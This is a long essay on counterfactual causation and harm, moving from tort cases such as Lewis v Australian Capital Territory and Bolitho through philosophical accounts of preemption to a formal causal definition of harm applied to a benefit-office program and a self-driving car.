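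The High Court of Australia reached a similar result in *Lewis v Australian Capital Territory* (2020). Steven Lewis had received a 12-month sentence, which he could serve in short periods of detention. He failed to report three times and once arrived with alcohol in his system. A board cancelled the arrangement without giving him a fair hearing, and he spent 82 days in full-time custody because of that invalid decision. But the statute required the board to cancel the arrangement after two missed periods. All five judges agreed that nominal damages were enough, although the trial judge had valued the 82 days at $100,000 in case a higher court took a different view.

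The judges gave different reasons. Chief Justice Kiefel and Justice Keane thought that Lewis had so little right to be at liberty that he had lost nothing real, and that the court did not need to consider what would have happened otherwise. Justice Gageler disagreed, because even a man under sentence may expect the state to detain him only according to law. He preferred to compare what happened with what would have happened if everyone with power over Lewis's liberty had acted lawfully.

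Lewis also relied on cases in which courts award money to people who have lost nothing. Someone who takes a horse from its stable and rides it owes the owner a hire fee, even if the exercise did the horse good. Justice Edelman accepted these cases but limited them to things that the owner could have charged others to use. Lewis could not have sold the state permission to imprison him, because his consent was irrelevant to whether it could do so.

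Ireland's Supreme Court declined the state's request to adopt *Lumba* in *G.E. v Commissioner of an Garda Síochána* (2022). A failed asylum seeker had left the country and returned from Northern Ireland, and immigration officers could lawfully have detained him. They used a detention order that omitted two statements the law required, and he spent 26 days in custody before the Supreme Court ordered his release. Officers immediately rearrested him with a corrected order. Justice Hogan left in place an award of €7,500, less than €300 a day. He held that damages for false imprisonment should include something to vindicate the right to liberty, except perhaps in "purely technical and fleeting" cases. The Irish constitution reinforced this conclusion, but he thought the common law required it anyway.

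These courts all held that the detention was a tort even if the claimant would otherwise have been detained lawfully. They disagree about whether violating the right to liberty warrants compensation when the claimant would have spent the same days in the same place. Justice Edelman objected that an award for the bare violation would have to be the same for 82 days as for 820. The Supreme Court of Ireland avoids that absurd result by treating fleeting detentions differently and by letting judges reduce an award because of the claimant's bad conduct, but this means nobody can say in advance how much an award will be.

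### The doctor who did not come

Negligence law has no such split, because a claimant without damage has no claim. The leading English case on a hypothetical decision in negligence is *Bolitho v City & Hackney HA*, which the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided in 1997. The barrister Martin Spencer recounts the facts in *Bolitho V. City and Hackney Health Authority* (1998). Patrick Bolitho was two years old and in hospital with croup in January 1984. At 12.40 one afternoon he turned white and could hardly breathe, then recovered. The same thing happened at two o'clock. Both times the ward sister called the registrar, a senior paediatric doctor. The registrar did not come, and the junior doctor she asked to go in her place never got the message because the pager's batteries were flat. At half past two Patrick's breathing and heart stopped. It took nine or ten minutes to revive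 him, and he suffered catastrophic brain damage. He died before the case was over.

The registrar, Dr Horn, was negligent because she neither attended Patrick nor made sure that a deputy did. But only intubating him (putting a tube into his windpipe) before the third episode would have saved him. Dr Horn said that she would not have done this even if she had come, and the trial judge believed her.

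Under a plain but-for test the claim would end there. Lord Browne-Wilkinson instead approved two questions, which a case summary from Hong Kong Polytechnic University quotes:

1. What would Dr Horn have done, or authorised someone to do, if she had attended?
2. If she would not have intubated, would that have been negligent?

The first question is factual, and other doctors' views of proper practice have no bearing on it. For the second, the court applied the *Bolam* test, the ordinary English standard for medical negligence, under which a doctor is not negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper. Patrick's family could win by showing either that the doctor would have intubated him or that failing to do so would have been negligent.

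Five experts for the family said any competent doctor would have intubated, at least after the second episode, but three for the hospital said the symptoms did not call for it. The judge admitted that the family's argument appealed to him as a layman, since two crises had already occurred and intubation was the safe option against a third. But intubating a small child means anaesthetising and ventilating him, which can itself kill, and a distinguished specialist in children's breathing disorders thought waiting was less risky. The House of Lords said a judge may reject expert opinion that does not withstand logical analysis, though this will be rare. The claim failed because the specialist's opinion did withstand it.

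Because of the second question, a doctor cannot defend a negligent absence by saying that she would have been negligent in person. Lord Justice Hobhouse had explained the reasoning a year earlier in *Joyce v Merton, Sutton and Wandsworth Health Authority*. The original fault makes no difference in such a case only because the defendant would have gone on to commit another. The claimant therefore succeeds by proving that he would have escaped injury "if proper care had continued to be taken". The court compares what happened to him with what would have happened if the defendant had done its job from then on, whatever the defendant's actual habits.

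In *Lewis*, Justice Gageler applied a similar rule to detention. He wrote that the law "would be an ass" if it denied compensation to an unlawfully imprisoned man because someone would have imprisoned him unlawfully anyway.

### Whether "no worse off" belongs to causation

Wright accepts most of these results but thinks judges often give the wrong reason for them. Under the NESS test, the board's invalid decision was a necessary part of the conditions that put Lewis in custody, so it caused his imprisonment whatever a fair hearing would have produced. The territory avoids paying because of the "no worse off" limit on liability. Wright (2022), in *Causation (Contribution) and the "No Worse Off" Limitation on Liability*, says this limit applies when the damage would have occurred "in the absence of any wrongful conduct by anyone". He says courts frequently apply it but seldom acknowledge it.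 He bases it on the principle that damages should restore people to their rightful position, and he criticises a draft of the third Restatement's remedies volume for rejecting it.

Justice Edelman gave the best reply in *Lewis* itself. Lewis's lawyers had borrowed a formula from Hart and Honoré, close to NESS, and pointed to the merged fires. The judge answered that damages compensate for loss, and that an act causes a loss only if it makes a difference to whether the claimant suffers it. In his view, a defendant who affected only how the damage came about should not pay for it without some exceptional justification. He accepted that there are exceptions, such as when a fraudster's lie helps to induce a decision that the victim would have made anyway, but he did not think they were a reason to abolish the rule. If "loss" already means being worse off than one would have been, Wright's limit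 is unnecessary.

But the reply depends on the word "lawfully," which is not part of the but-for test. Justice Edelman asks whether the loss would *lawfully* have occurred without the wrongful act. Suppose that a second invalid decision would have put Lewis in custody for the same 82 days. The first decision then made no difference to how long he was locked up, but on Justice Edelman's test it still caused his loss. The but-for test cannot produce that result, because it depends only on what would have happened. In the benefit office example, R = 1 when A = 0 whether the caseworker's refusal would have been lawful or careless. The word "lawfully" adds a judgment about which alternatives a defendant may rely on, and Wright's account has the advantage of stating that judgment openly instead of treating it as part of causation.

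Justice Gageler came closer to Wright. He said that courts look at how things came about when they decide liability, and consider what made a difference only when they assess compensation. He also defended the assumption that everyone would have acted lawfully, treating it as a policy of the common law rather than a finding of fact.

### Who has to prove it

How a court classifies the argument that "it would have happened anyway" affects the burden of proof. If the argument means that the defendant did not cause the loss, the claimant normally has to disprove it. If it limits the liability of a defendant who did cause the loss, it is natural to make the defendant prove it.

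English negligence law puts the burden of proof on the claimant, so Patrick's family had to prove one of their two routes. In a 2011 email exchange with Wright, *Blaming the Scots for the common law's factual causation follies*, the legal scholar Sandy Steel said that a claimant must usually show that the breach left him worse off, or that a tort would otherwise have caused the loss. The reply was that a wrongdoer should not benefit from the lucky accident that the harm would have happened anyway, unless this is at least "clear and convincing".

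Spencer thinks *Bolitho* was hard on the family for a related reason. If the registrar had come, she might have noticed something in Patrick's condition that changed her mind. Nobody can know, because she did not come. He thinks courts should assume that every unknown fact favoured intubation. He draws on an eighteenth-century case in which a chimney sweep found a jewel and took it to a jeweller, who kept the stone. Because the jeweller would not produce it, the judge told the jury to value it as a stone of the finest quality. An office that stops its caseworkers from reading claims creates the same kind of gap in the evidence, because nobody can say what a caseworker would have noticed in this man's file.

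American constitutional law requires the government to prove that the harm would have happened anyway. In *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977), a school board declined to renew the contract of a teacher who had, among other things, telephoned a radio station about a school memo. The U.S. Supreme Court required him to show that his protected speech was a motivating factor in the decision. The board could then defend itself by proving, on the balance of probabilities, that it would have made the same decision without that speech. The Court aimed to leave the teacher in the same position as if he had never made the call.

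Lawyers call this the same-decision defence. In *Texas v. Lesage* (1999), the court applied it to a man who sought damages after being rejected for a doctoral programme by a university that considered race in admissions. Proof that the university would have rejected him anyway defeats liability on such a claim, whereas under *Lumba* the same argument affects only damages. Someone who asks a court to stop a continuing policy does not face the same obstacle. American law also does not always let the argument defeat liability. In *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), a case about pupils suspended without a proper hearing, the court held that a violation of the right to a hearing earns nominal damages even without proof of actual injury.

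### The caseworker in three versions

Suppose the man sues the benefit office for negligence, and the court accepts that the office owed him a duty of care, which it might not. The court must first identify the wrongful act so that it can ask what would have happened without it. If the fault was leaving the error in a program that has replaced the caseworker, the court considers what the program would have done without the error. It would have interpreted back payments correctly and approved the claim, so what the caseworker would have done is irrelevant. What she would have done matters if the fault was deploying the program at all, or if she is a backup reviewer, as in the versions below.

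**The caseworker's refusal would have been lawful.** In this variation, the man has savings above the legal limit, which the program never checked but the caseworker would have found. He was never entitled to the benefit, so he has lost nothing and his negligence claim fails completely. On Wright's account, the program still caused the refusal, but the "no worse off" limit protects the office from liability. If the program had instead ordered the man's detention, and a caseworker would lawfully have ordered it too, the office would be liable for false imprisonment. It would owe nominal damages in England or Australia and probably more in Ireland.

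The office would also have to show that she *would* have found the savings, not merely that she could have. Justice Edelman criticised an English decision on this point. Police had planned to arrest three men at once, but the officer who knew the evidence got stuck in traffic, and a colleague who did not know the evidence arrested one of the men unlawfully. The Court of Appeal considered what would have happened if the police had understood the law, and awarded nominal damages. Justice Edelman would instead have assumed only that the unlawful arrest had not happened, and then considered whether a lawful one would have followed.

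A refusal can also be mistaken without being negligent. Suppose the man was entitled to the benefit after all, but a confusing letter from his pension provider would have misled even a careful caseworker. Under *Bolitho* he loses his claim for damages, although the office should have paid him. The office would need to point to a practice that responsible professionals accept as proper and can defend logically. Showing that caseworkers often make this mistake would not be enough.

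**Her refusal would have been negligent.** This is the original case, assuming she misreads back payments through carelessness. She works for the office, so under *Bolitho* it cannot defend itself by arguing that she would have refused him too, because that refusal would also have been its fault. The man recovers the benefit he lost. In the earlier example of 100 wrongful refusals, the caseworker would also have made 60. An office at fault for deploying the program would be liable for all 100 if her mistakes would have been negligent, but for only the other 40 if she would have made them despite taking reasonable care.

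**Her refusal would have been another body's negligence.** The backup reviewer may work for the city council, or the man may be suing the software company, which does not employ the office's caseworker. Lord Justice Hobhouse spoke only of further fault by the defendant, so his explanation does not quite cover this situation. But Steel, summarising English law, refers to loss through "a tort" without saying whose. Justice Gageler excluded "the same or other unlawful conduct", and Wright's limit requires that nobody would have acted wrongfully. On these last three views, the man still recovers. Otherwise the company could escape liability by pointing to the council's carelessness, and the man could not sue the council, because it never handled his claim.

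## Harm as being made worse off, and a death that was coming anyway

In *Lewis*, Justice Edelman reasoned that damages depend on loss, and that loss depends on whether the defendant's act made a difference to the claimant. Philosophers have built an account of harm on the same comparison between what happened and what would have happened without the act, but they do not assume that everyone would have acted lawfully. They test the account on cases in which a person dies of one cause just before another would have killed them.

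In the best-known case, from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack. A millisecond later, a flaming cannonball hits his body, and it would have killed him if he had still been alive. Most people think the heart attack harmed him, but the most popular account of harm implies that it did not.

### Why the heart attack comes out harmless

The counterfactual comparative account (CCA) compares how well a person's life actually goes on the whole (W) with how well it goes in the closest possible world without a given event (W*). That world is the one most like ours apart from the event's absence. The event harmed the person if W* is greater than W, and the size of the harm is the difference. The event benefited him if W* is less than W, and did neither if the two are equal.

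Neil Feit, quoted in Immerman's *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, calls this the most plausible account and says that philosophers widely acknowledge it as such. Klocksiem (2012) argues in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* that harm essentially involves such a comparison. The account fits the idea that to harm someone is to make things worse for him. It also explains why death harms a person who had a good future ahead of her but not one who faced only suffering, as Jedenheim Edling (2021) points out in *A new principle of plural harm*. Under this account, someone who keeps a patient from the treatment she needs harms her, even if her condition stays the same. This matters for the benefit claim, because the refusal took away nothing that the man already had.

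If we remove only the heart attack, the cannonball kills Batman a millisecond later. The extra millisecond adds nothing to his life, so W* equals W and, on this account, the heart attack did not harm him. If we remove only the cannonball, he still dies of the heart attack, so the cannonball did not harm him either. Yet he would have lived if neither had happened.

Overdetermination has the same result. In Derek Parfit's example, X and Y shoot a man simultaneously, and either shot would have killed him. If one of them had not fired, the other's shot would still have killed him, so on this account neither shot harmed him. Jedenheim Edling finds this unacceptable, since the man clearly suffered a harm and something must have caused it. Petersson (2018) gives a milder example in *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities* that exactly matches the parallel reviewer. A journal rejects any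 paper that one of its two reviewers wants to reject, and both want to reject his. On this account neither recommendation harmed him, because the other was enough for rejection.

The benefit claimant is in Batman's position, because the caseworker would have refused him if the program had not. The CCA therefore implies that the program did not harm him. If the program refused him on Tuesday and the caseworker would not have done so until Thursday, the CCA can even imply that the program benefited him, because he could appeal two days sooner.

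A better theory of causation would not change this. Petersson considers a late proposal by David Lewis that a cause need only affect exactly how an event occurs. If one reviewer had liked the paper, the rejection letter would have read a little differently, so each reviewer helped to cause that exact rejection. But a slightly different rejection letter would not have left the author better off. Similarly, the NESS test can show that the program caused the refusal, but not that the man would have had more money without the program.

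### Accepting the verdict

Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, accepts that the heart attack did not harm Batman overall, but thinks it harmed him *pro tanto*, meaning in some respect. Life-saving surgery harms a patient pro tanto because it is invasive, but benefits her overall. The heart attack harmed Batman pro tanto because it hurt, and because it belonged to a group of events that together deprived him of his future. On balance it did not leave him worse off, unless the cannonball would have hurt less. Bradley concedes that this is somewhat plausible, since Batman probably would not care which of the two killed him, and should not care.

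The verdict is harder to accept when the person who does the harm would also have caused the alternative. In Alastair Norcross's example, the basketball coach Bobby Knight loses his temper with a philosopher, Phil, and chokes him. Knight would have dismembered Phil if he hadn't learned some anger management. The CCA implies that the choking benefited Phil. Bradley complains that people could then make their painful acts beneficial just by becoming the sort of lunatic who would otherwise do something much worse.

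Hanna agrees that this result is wrong if Knight acted freely. For free acts, he instead asks how Phil would have fared if Knight had not acted on the same fundamental intention, which was to hurt Phil. Knight would then have left him alone, so the choking harmed him. Immerman replies with a case in which Knight also believes that hitting people with a baseball bat makes them better people. If Knight had not wanted to hurt Phil, he would have hit him with the bat to improve him, and done more damage than the choking did. Hanna's rule then implies that the choking did not harm Phil.

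Hanna keeps the original CCA for events that are not free acts, and he also applies it when one agent's act forestalls another's. So whether the program's refusal was a mere event or an act that forestalled the caseworker's, it did the man no overall harm, though the refusal letter may have harmed him pro tanto by upsetting him. The answer could change if we treat the office as a single agent that refuses people sometimes through its program and sometimes through its caseworker. The office would then resemble Knight, who would have hurt Phil one way or the other.

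### Harming together

Parfit argued that the two shooters, X and Y, harmed the man together, because he would have lived if both had acted differently. This test needs a limit, because if Fred Astaire was dancing nearby, the man would also have lived if X, Y and Astaire had all acted differently. Parfit therefore counted only the smallest group of people for which this is true.

Feit applied the idea to events. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023), in *Plural harm*, state a simple version, on which a group of events harms a person if it meets two conditions:

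1. The person would have been better off if none of the events had occurred.
2. No smaller group drawn from the same events meets the first condition.

A "group" can be a single event, so this rule includes the CCA. With a parallel reviewer, the man gets his benefit only if both A and H are set to 0. The program's and the caseworker's refusals therefore harmed him together, although neither did alone.

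Feit found the simple version of the rule too narrow. In the earlier example, where a program and two caseworkers all vote to refuse a claim and two votes are enough, each pair of votes is harmful under this version, but the three votes together are not. Feit therefore lets harmful groups combine into larger ones. Jedenheim Edling revises the second condition to deal with cases like Knight's, but he also lets harmful groups combine.

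Carlson and colleagues show that combining groups leads to a contradiction. A man with a headache takes two painkillers. Either pill alone would have cured him without side effects, but the two together cure the headache and give him mild heartburn. Without the first pill, he would still have taken the second and been better off, so the first pill harmed him. By the same reasoning, the second harmed him too. If combining harmful groups always makes a harmful group, the two pills together harmed him. But if he had taken neither, he would still have the headache, which is worse than the heartburn, while leaving out just one pill would not have made him worse off. By the matching rule for benefit, the two pills together therefore benefited him, which is a contradiction because nothing can both harm and benefit the same person overall.

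Going back to the simple version would avoid the contradiction, but Carlson and colleagues think it still misses central intuitions about harm. They find it more natural to judge that *each* shot harmed the man, and no rule that includes the CCA is consistent with that judgment.

Petersson has a more basic objection. His two reviewers decided independently. If they had not both recommended rejection, one of them still would have, and the journal would still have rejected the paper. So the pair of recommendations made no more difference than either did alone. Under the plural rule, the pair makes a difference only if we imagine that neither reviewer recommended rejection, which departs further from what happened. Petersson concludes that if harming someone means making a difference for the worse, the two reviewers together are as harmless as each is alone.

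This is a serious problem for anyone who adopted the CCA because they believe that harm makes a difference. It matters less to an office deciding what to fix, because the office can both correct the program and retrain the caseworker.

The backup reviewer is a harder case for plural harm because the caseworker never acted. The cannonball actually hit Batman's body, so it can form a group with the heart attack. In the benefit office, only the system's refusal happened, and the caseworker's hypothetical refusal is what Feit calls an unavailable event. He suggests looking for actual events that would have led to the hypothetical one. In the Knight case, he proposes the feelings of rage that would have led to the dismemberment.

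This seems to work for the benefit office at first. Suppose a training session taught the caseworker to misread back payments. If it had taught her the right rule, the program would still have refused the man, and if the program had not refused him, she would have. He would have been paid only if neither the bad session nor the program's refusal had happened, so the two together harmed him.

But the training session played no part in the refusal he received, just as the tea Mary never drank played no part in her death. The result also depends on where the program's error came from. If its developers trained it on the caseworker's past decisions, a better session in March would have prevented both her mistake and the program's. The session then meets both conditions alone, and a group that also contains the program's refusal is too large. So under the rule the blame falls on the session and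 not on the program's refusal, the only one the man received.

### Comparing with doing nothing

Immerman proposes instead that you harm someone if you leave him worse off than if you had done nothing to him. Phil would have been better off if Knight had left him alone, so the choking harmed him. The account also avoids counting harmless acts as harmful. Suppose you cheer up a sad friend with a few kind words, and would otherwise have taken her out for a meal that she would have enjoyed more. The CCA implies that your kind words harmed her, but Immerman's account does not, because she is better off than if you had done nothing.

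Under this account, however, the backup arrangement does not involve harm. Immerman imagines two rival gangsters who both have orders to kill a politician. One kills him, knowing that the other would otherwise have done it. The politician would still have died if the killer had done nothing, so on this account the killer did not harm him. Immerman admits that this may seem counterintuitive but defends it. Likewise, if the program had done nothing about the man's claim, the caseworker would have refused it.

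Doing nothing is also an awkward baseline for benefit claims, because the man normally gets no money if nobody in the office touches his file. Immerman distinguishes harming people from failing to benefit them. Batman fails to benefit his friend Robin, for example, when he buys golf clubs for him and then decides to keep them. By that standard, a wrongful refusal is usually a failure to benefit rather than a harm, even if no caseworker would have repeated the mistake. But if the office automatically paid every claim that nobody refused, a program and a parallel caseworker who both refused the man would together have harmed him. Immerman adds that a failure to benefit can be very bad, for instance when someone has taken on an obligation to help and does not do so. A benefit office has taken on such an obligation.

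Johansson and Risberg (2025), in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, object that the account gives the wrong result when someone does several things at once, as people often do. In their example, Alexandra kicks Brianna while singing her a song so pleasant that it outweighs the pain. If Alexandra had done nothing to her, Brianna would have missed the song and been worse off, so the account implies that the kick did not harm her. By the same reasoning, an office could wrongly refuse a man's housing benefit without harming him if the same letter awarded him a larger disability payment.

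One attempted repair of the account compares a world where Alexandra only kicks Brianna with a world where Alexandra does nothing to her. This gives the right result for the kick, but it fails when a woman injects her patient with two chemicals that cause great pain separately and great pleasure together. The patient feels only pleasure, yet the repaired account implies that each injection harmed the patient.

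An earlier objection by Johansson and Risberg is closer to the case of the backup reviewer. Phil asks Bobby Knight the way to the library, and Knight chokes him. If Knight had done nothing, Phil would have gone into the wrong building, where Knight's equally aggressive brother would have choked him. Johansson and Risberg still believe Knight harmed Phil, but they now concede that the opposite view could be defended, because Phil was already on a path that would have left him no better off. The man's claim was similarly already on its way to the caseworker.

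### Choosing the alternative

Klocksiem defends the CCA by arguing that what would have happened without an event depends on context. If we compare the choking with a world where Knight leaves Phil alone, the choking harmed Phil. Immerman answers that we are told explicitly what Knight would otherwise have done, and we still judge that he harmed Phil.

*Harm and Causation* (Northcott, 2015) instead makes the alternative part of the definition. An event harms a person relative to a given alternative if the event's happening rather than that alternative causes a worse outcome for the person rather than a better one. If the caseworker would also have refused the claim, the program's refusal did not harm the man compared with passing the claim to the caseworker, but it did harm him compared with the office assessing the claim correctly.

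Immerman objects that almost any act is then harmful relative to something. Giving a needy person $100 harms her relative to giving her $200. *Some Acts Really Harm* (2025), a reply to Norcross, makes the related point that tort law needs a definite answer about whether a particular act harmed a particular person.

Northcott responds that context, including social norms, determines which alternative matters. If a friend agrees to water your plants and lets them die, she has harmed you. The Queen of England did not water them either, but she has not harmed you, because nobody expected her to. An office that handles benefit claims is supposed to decide them correctly, so on this approach the natural alternative to the program's refusal is a correct decision, and the program harmed the man. But someone deciding whether to buy the program would reasonably compare it with the caseworker, and relative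 to her it did not harm him.

Northcott also doubts that our intuitions about preemption are reliable, and he gives three examples with the same structure:

- A batter hits a ball towards the moon, where two astronauts are standing, and a fielder catches it. It would otherwise have fallen to the ground. Most people deny that the catch prevented harm to the astronauts.
- A departing hotel guest returns an unused drinks coupon. The receptionist gives it to a new guest, whose free drink makes him ill. The receptionist had plenty of other coupons. Most people deny that the departing guest harmed the new one.
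- A loan shark breaks a shopkeeper's legs just before some hired thugs arrive to do the same. Most people say that the loan shark harmed him.

In *Pre-emption cases may support, not undermine, the counterfactual theory of causation* (2021), Northcott argues that intuition opposes the simple counterfactual theory in only some preemption cases, and concludes that the way a story is told strongly influences our judgements. One difference between his examples is that the loan shark meant to hurt someone. A program that misreads a back payment has no such intention, so intuitions about loan sharks may be a poor guide to it.

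In *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, Thieme argues that the CCA goes wrong because it evaluates every act by the same criterion. In his view, a situation raises questions about what would be good for a person, and only some acts are relevant alternatives for answering them. If the question is whether the man gets his benefit, the relevant alternatives are presumably paying him and refusing him. The program's refusal would then count as harmful whether the reviewer is a backup or works in parallel.

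### Causing someone to be worse off

On causal accounts, an event harms a person if it causes her to be worse off. Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, defends such an account without committing to a theory of causation, so we could combine it with the NESS test. But we still have to say what she is worse off *than*. If we compare her condition with how she would otherwise have been, the heart attack is a problem again.

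Zhou holds that to be harmed is to be made worse off than before. Batman was alive before the heart attack and dead after it, so the heart attack harmed him. The benefit claimant, though, had no housing benefit before or after the refusal. On this account, a program harms a tenant if it stops his existing payments, but refusing to start them harms him only if it causes some further decline, such as rent arrears. Northcott raises the same problem with the example of someone who stops a surgeon from curing a blind patient. The patient is no worse off than before, but has clearly suffered a harm. Zhou argues that the account survives the objections that critics consider fatal.

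One could also drop the comparison and say that an event harms a person if it causes him to be in a bad state, such as being unable to pay his rent. Combined with the NESS test, this definition gives the verdicts many people want. The program harmed the man if there was a backup reviewer, and the program and the caseworker each harmed him if they worked in parallel. But Northcott describes two people with dim vision, one of whom lost good sight in an accident while the other was blind until a surgeon operated. Because the surgeon caused her patient's dim vision, the definition wrongly implies that she harmed him.

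Judith Jarvis Thomson's definition can handle the surgeon case because it also requires that the event prevent the person, by the same means, from being in some better state. Northcott objects that Thomson leaves causation to intuition, which avoids the problem of preemption without solving it.

### Whether to keep repairing the account

The table shows what each account implies about who or what harmed the benefit claimant.

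| Account | Backup reviewer | Parallel reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, including Hanna's version | Nothing, overall | Nothing, overall |
| Plural harm | The program's refusal together with an event behind the caseworker's error | The two refusals together |
| Worse than nothing | Nothing | The two refusals together, but only if the office pays any claim that nobody refuses |
| Contrastive | The program, compared with a correct decision by the office | Each refusal, compared with a correct decision by the office |
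| Question-centred | The program, if the question is whether he gets paid | Each refusal, if the question is whether he gets paid |
| Causal, worse off than before | The program, if he suffers a further decline | Each refusal, if he suffers a further decline |
| Causal, bad state | The program | Each refusal |

In an earlier paper, which Immerman quotes, Johansson and Risberg examined several repairs to the CCA and found that the preemption problem returns "in a systematic way". Each repair specifies a world to compare with ours, and Johansson and Risberg expect that there will always be cases where the person's welfare in that world has nothing to do with whether the event harmed her. They do not claim to have proved this, but they recommend looking for a different kind of theory rather than adding more clauses. Their 2025 paper is more favorable to the original CCA, which at least gives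 the right verdicts on the kick and the song.

In *The New Challenge of Preemption and Overdetermination*, Thieme (2026) argues that philosophers have missed the real significance of these cases. He thinks they show that harm depends on grounding, the relation that holds when one fact obtains in virtue of another. He argues that no version of the counterfactual account meets this challenge and proposes a new account that gives grounding a role.

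The philosopher Adam Wingårdh, whose paper is discussed in LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), argues that in most standard cases of harm it is neither true that the victim would have been better off nor true that he would not have been. Peet and Pitcovski reach a similar conclusion in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value* (2022). They argue that if physical processes involve chance, the standard approach to counterfactuals leaves it extremely indeterminate how good or bad any event was for anyone. In the invented benefit case, the caseworker is stipulated to refuse. But if a real caseworker sometimes catches the mistake, there may be no fact about what she would have done with this man's file.

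Bradley calls the attempts to explain harm "a mess" and recommends that moral theorists stop using the concept altogether. Beckers and colleagues quote his remark in a paper that instead offers a formal definition of harm. Some defenders of the CCA keep the concept but give it a smaller role in ethics. *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023) argues that Feit's defence of this position fails. Even without the concept of harm, we would still have to decide what the office in the benefit case owed the man and whether it matters that he would have been refused anyway.

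### Responsibility without harm

Suppose the CCA is right and the program did not harm the man. Someone may still be responsible for what happened to him.

Petersson accepts that neither reviewer harmed him, and that the two did not harm him together. But he thinks an act can be wrong because it belongs to the smallest group of acts without which someone would have been better off, and that whoever performs it can share responsibility for the outcome. He therefore rejects what Christopher Kutz calls the "Individual Difference Principle", that people are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to whether it occurred. Kutz replaces it with a principle based on people's intentions to take part in something collective, while Petersson prefers to keep requiring causal involvement. A reviewer who recommends rejection sets off a process that tends towards rejection, whatever the other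 reviewer does. Similarly, a developer who leaves an error in a benefits program sets off a process that tends towards wrongful refusals, even if a caseworker makes the same mistake.

The man can also complain that the office violated his rights, because he was entitled to the benefit and the office owed him a correct decision. The detainees in *Lumba* won on liability for a similar reason, although they would have been detained anyway. The violation may also explain part of the intuition that the program harmed him, since Hanna notes that people are more likely to call an act harmful if they think it was wrong.

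Finally, people can be at fault for imposing risks. *Undesirably risky affairs* (Zhou 2024) reports that, on the dominant view, exposing someone to a risk of harm does not itself harm him, but argues that exposure to an unwanted risk can. On either view, an office that deploys a program without checking how it handles back payments puts everyone who has received such a payment at risk. All 100 people wrongly refused in the earlier example can complain that nobody checked, although only 40 of them can say that the deployment left them worse off.

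## A formal test of harm, applied to a self-driving car

Regulators would find it hard to follow Bradley's advice to stop using the concept of harm. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern count more than 25 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the European Commission's proposal for an AI Act. People can often apply these words without a definition, but a machine has no informal understanding of harm, so Beckers and his co-authors argue that it needs a formal definition. They replace the CCA's but-for comparison with a more refined test of causation and measure outcomes against a default level of welfare.

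The main example is a car accident. Under the manufacturer's standard, the driver of a self-driving car doesn't have to watch the road, and gets ten seconds to take over when the car alerts him. Bob's car detects a stationary car that it will hit in eight seconds. Since that leaves too little time, the software doesn't alert him. It steers into the safety fence, which injures him. If it had done nothing, the collision would have injured Bob and the other driver much more severely. Bob says that the car harmed him. He also says that if it had alerted him, he would have swerved into the oncoming traffic and back, and escaped unhurt.

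### The modified definition of a cause

The original Halpern-Pearl definition let us set H to 0 for the parallel reviewer, even though the caseworker did refuse. Halpern withdrew that permission in 2015. Under his modified definition, we may hold other variables fixed while we change the suspected cause, but only at the values they actually had. X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

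- **AC1:** X = x and φ both actually happened.
- **AC2:** There is a set of other variables W, with actual values w, such that φ would not have happened if X had been x′ and W had stayed at w. In symbols, [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ.
- **AC3:** X is minimal, so no smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

If W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. AC3 keeps irrelevant events out of the cause, such as a sneeze while dropping a lit cigarette. X can be a group of events, each of which is then "part of a cause".

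Halpern imposes the restriction because, when we blame Suzy for the broken bottle, we point to the fact that her rock actually hit it and Billy's did not. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit and suppose that Suzy did not throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Holding actual facts fixed never makes Billy's throw a cause. Halpern doesn't claim to have proved that this definition is right, and he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is.

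### From causing to harming

Beckers and colleagues give every outcome o a utility u(o) between 0 and 1, and add a default utility d. An event X = x that led to outcome o harms a person if there is an alternative x′ for which the first two conditions below hold. It *strictly* harms the person if the third holds as well. (The labels are theirs and have nothing to do with the variable H.)

- **H1:** The outcome is below the default, so u(o) < d.
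- **H2:** X = x rather than x′ caused o rather than some better outcome o′, so u(o) < u(o′).
- **H3:** The alternative would not really have been worse. If o″ is what would have followed from x′ with nothing held fixed, then u(o) ≤ u(o″).

The CCA only compares o with o″. It has no default, and it never holds facts fixed.

H1 separates harming people from failing to benefit them. A customer who doesn't tip leaves the waiter worse off than if he had tipped. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, the default is receiving a tip, so the customer harms the waiter. In a country where nobody expects a tip, the customer doesn't harm the waiter, because the default is different even though the causal structure is the same.

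H2 is necessary because it may be impossible to achieve the default. Suppose surgery can give a patient only temporary relief from a disease. Even after a successful operation, she is worse off than the default of being healthy, but it would be odd to say the surgeon harmed her, since no alternative would have led to a better outcome.

### The car with two options, then three

The manufacturer gave the software two options in such an emergency: do nothing (F = 0) or steer into the fence (F = 1). The model has these equations, where C = 1 means that there is a stationary car ahead:

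- F = C
- FH = F (the car hits the fence)
- CH = C and not-FH (it hits the stationary car)
- O = 1 if it hits neither, 0.5 if it hits the fence, and 0 if it hits the stationary car

Bob's utility equals O, and the default is that he is unhurt, so d = 1. In the accident, F = 1, FH = 1, CH = 0 and O = 0.5. H1 holds because O is below the default.

For H2, we hold CH at its actual value of 0 and set F to 0. The car then hits neither the fence nor the stationary car, so O = 1. Steering into the fence rather than doing nothing therefore caused Bob to be mildly injured rather than unhurt, and the car harmed him. But if we set F to 0 and hold nothing fixed, the car hits the stationary car and O = 0, so H3 fails and the harm was not strict. The manufacturer can argue that its policy harmed Bob but was justified.

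Bob would add a third option, F = 2, in which the car alerts him.

| Alternative to steering into the fence | O with CH held at 0 | O with nothing held fixed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 0 | Harm, but not strict harm |
| Alert Bob, who swerves in time | 1 | 1 | Strict harm |
| Alert Bob, who reacts too late | 1 | 0 | Harm, but not strict harm |

Adding the option of alerting Bob changes the verdict to strict harm, but only if he is right about his driving. Beckers and colleagues want to show exactly where Bob and the manufacturer disagree, without trying to settle the dispute. Here the two sides disagree about whether alerting Bob was a real option and what he would have done.

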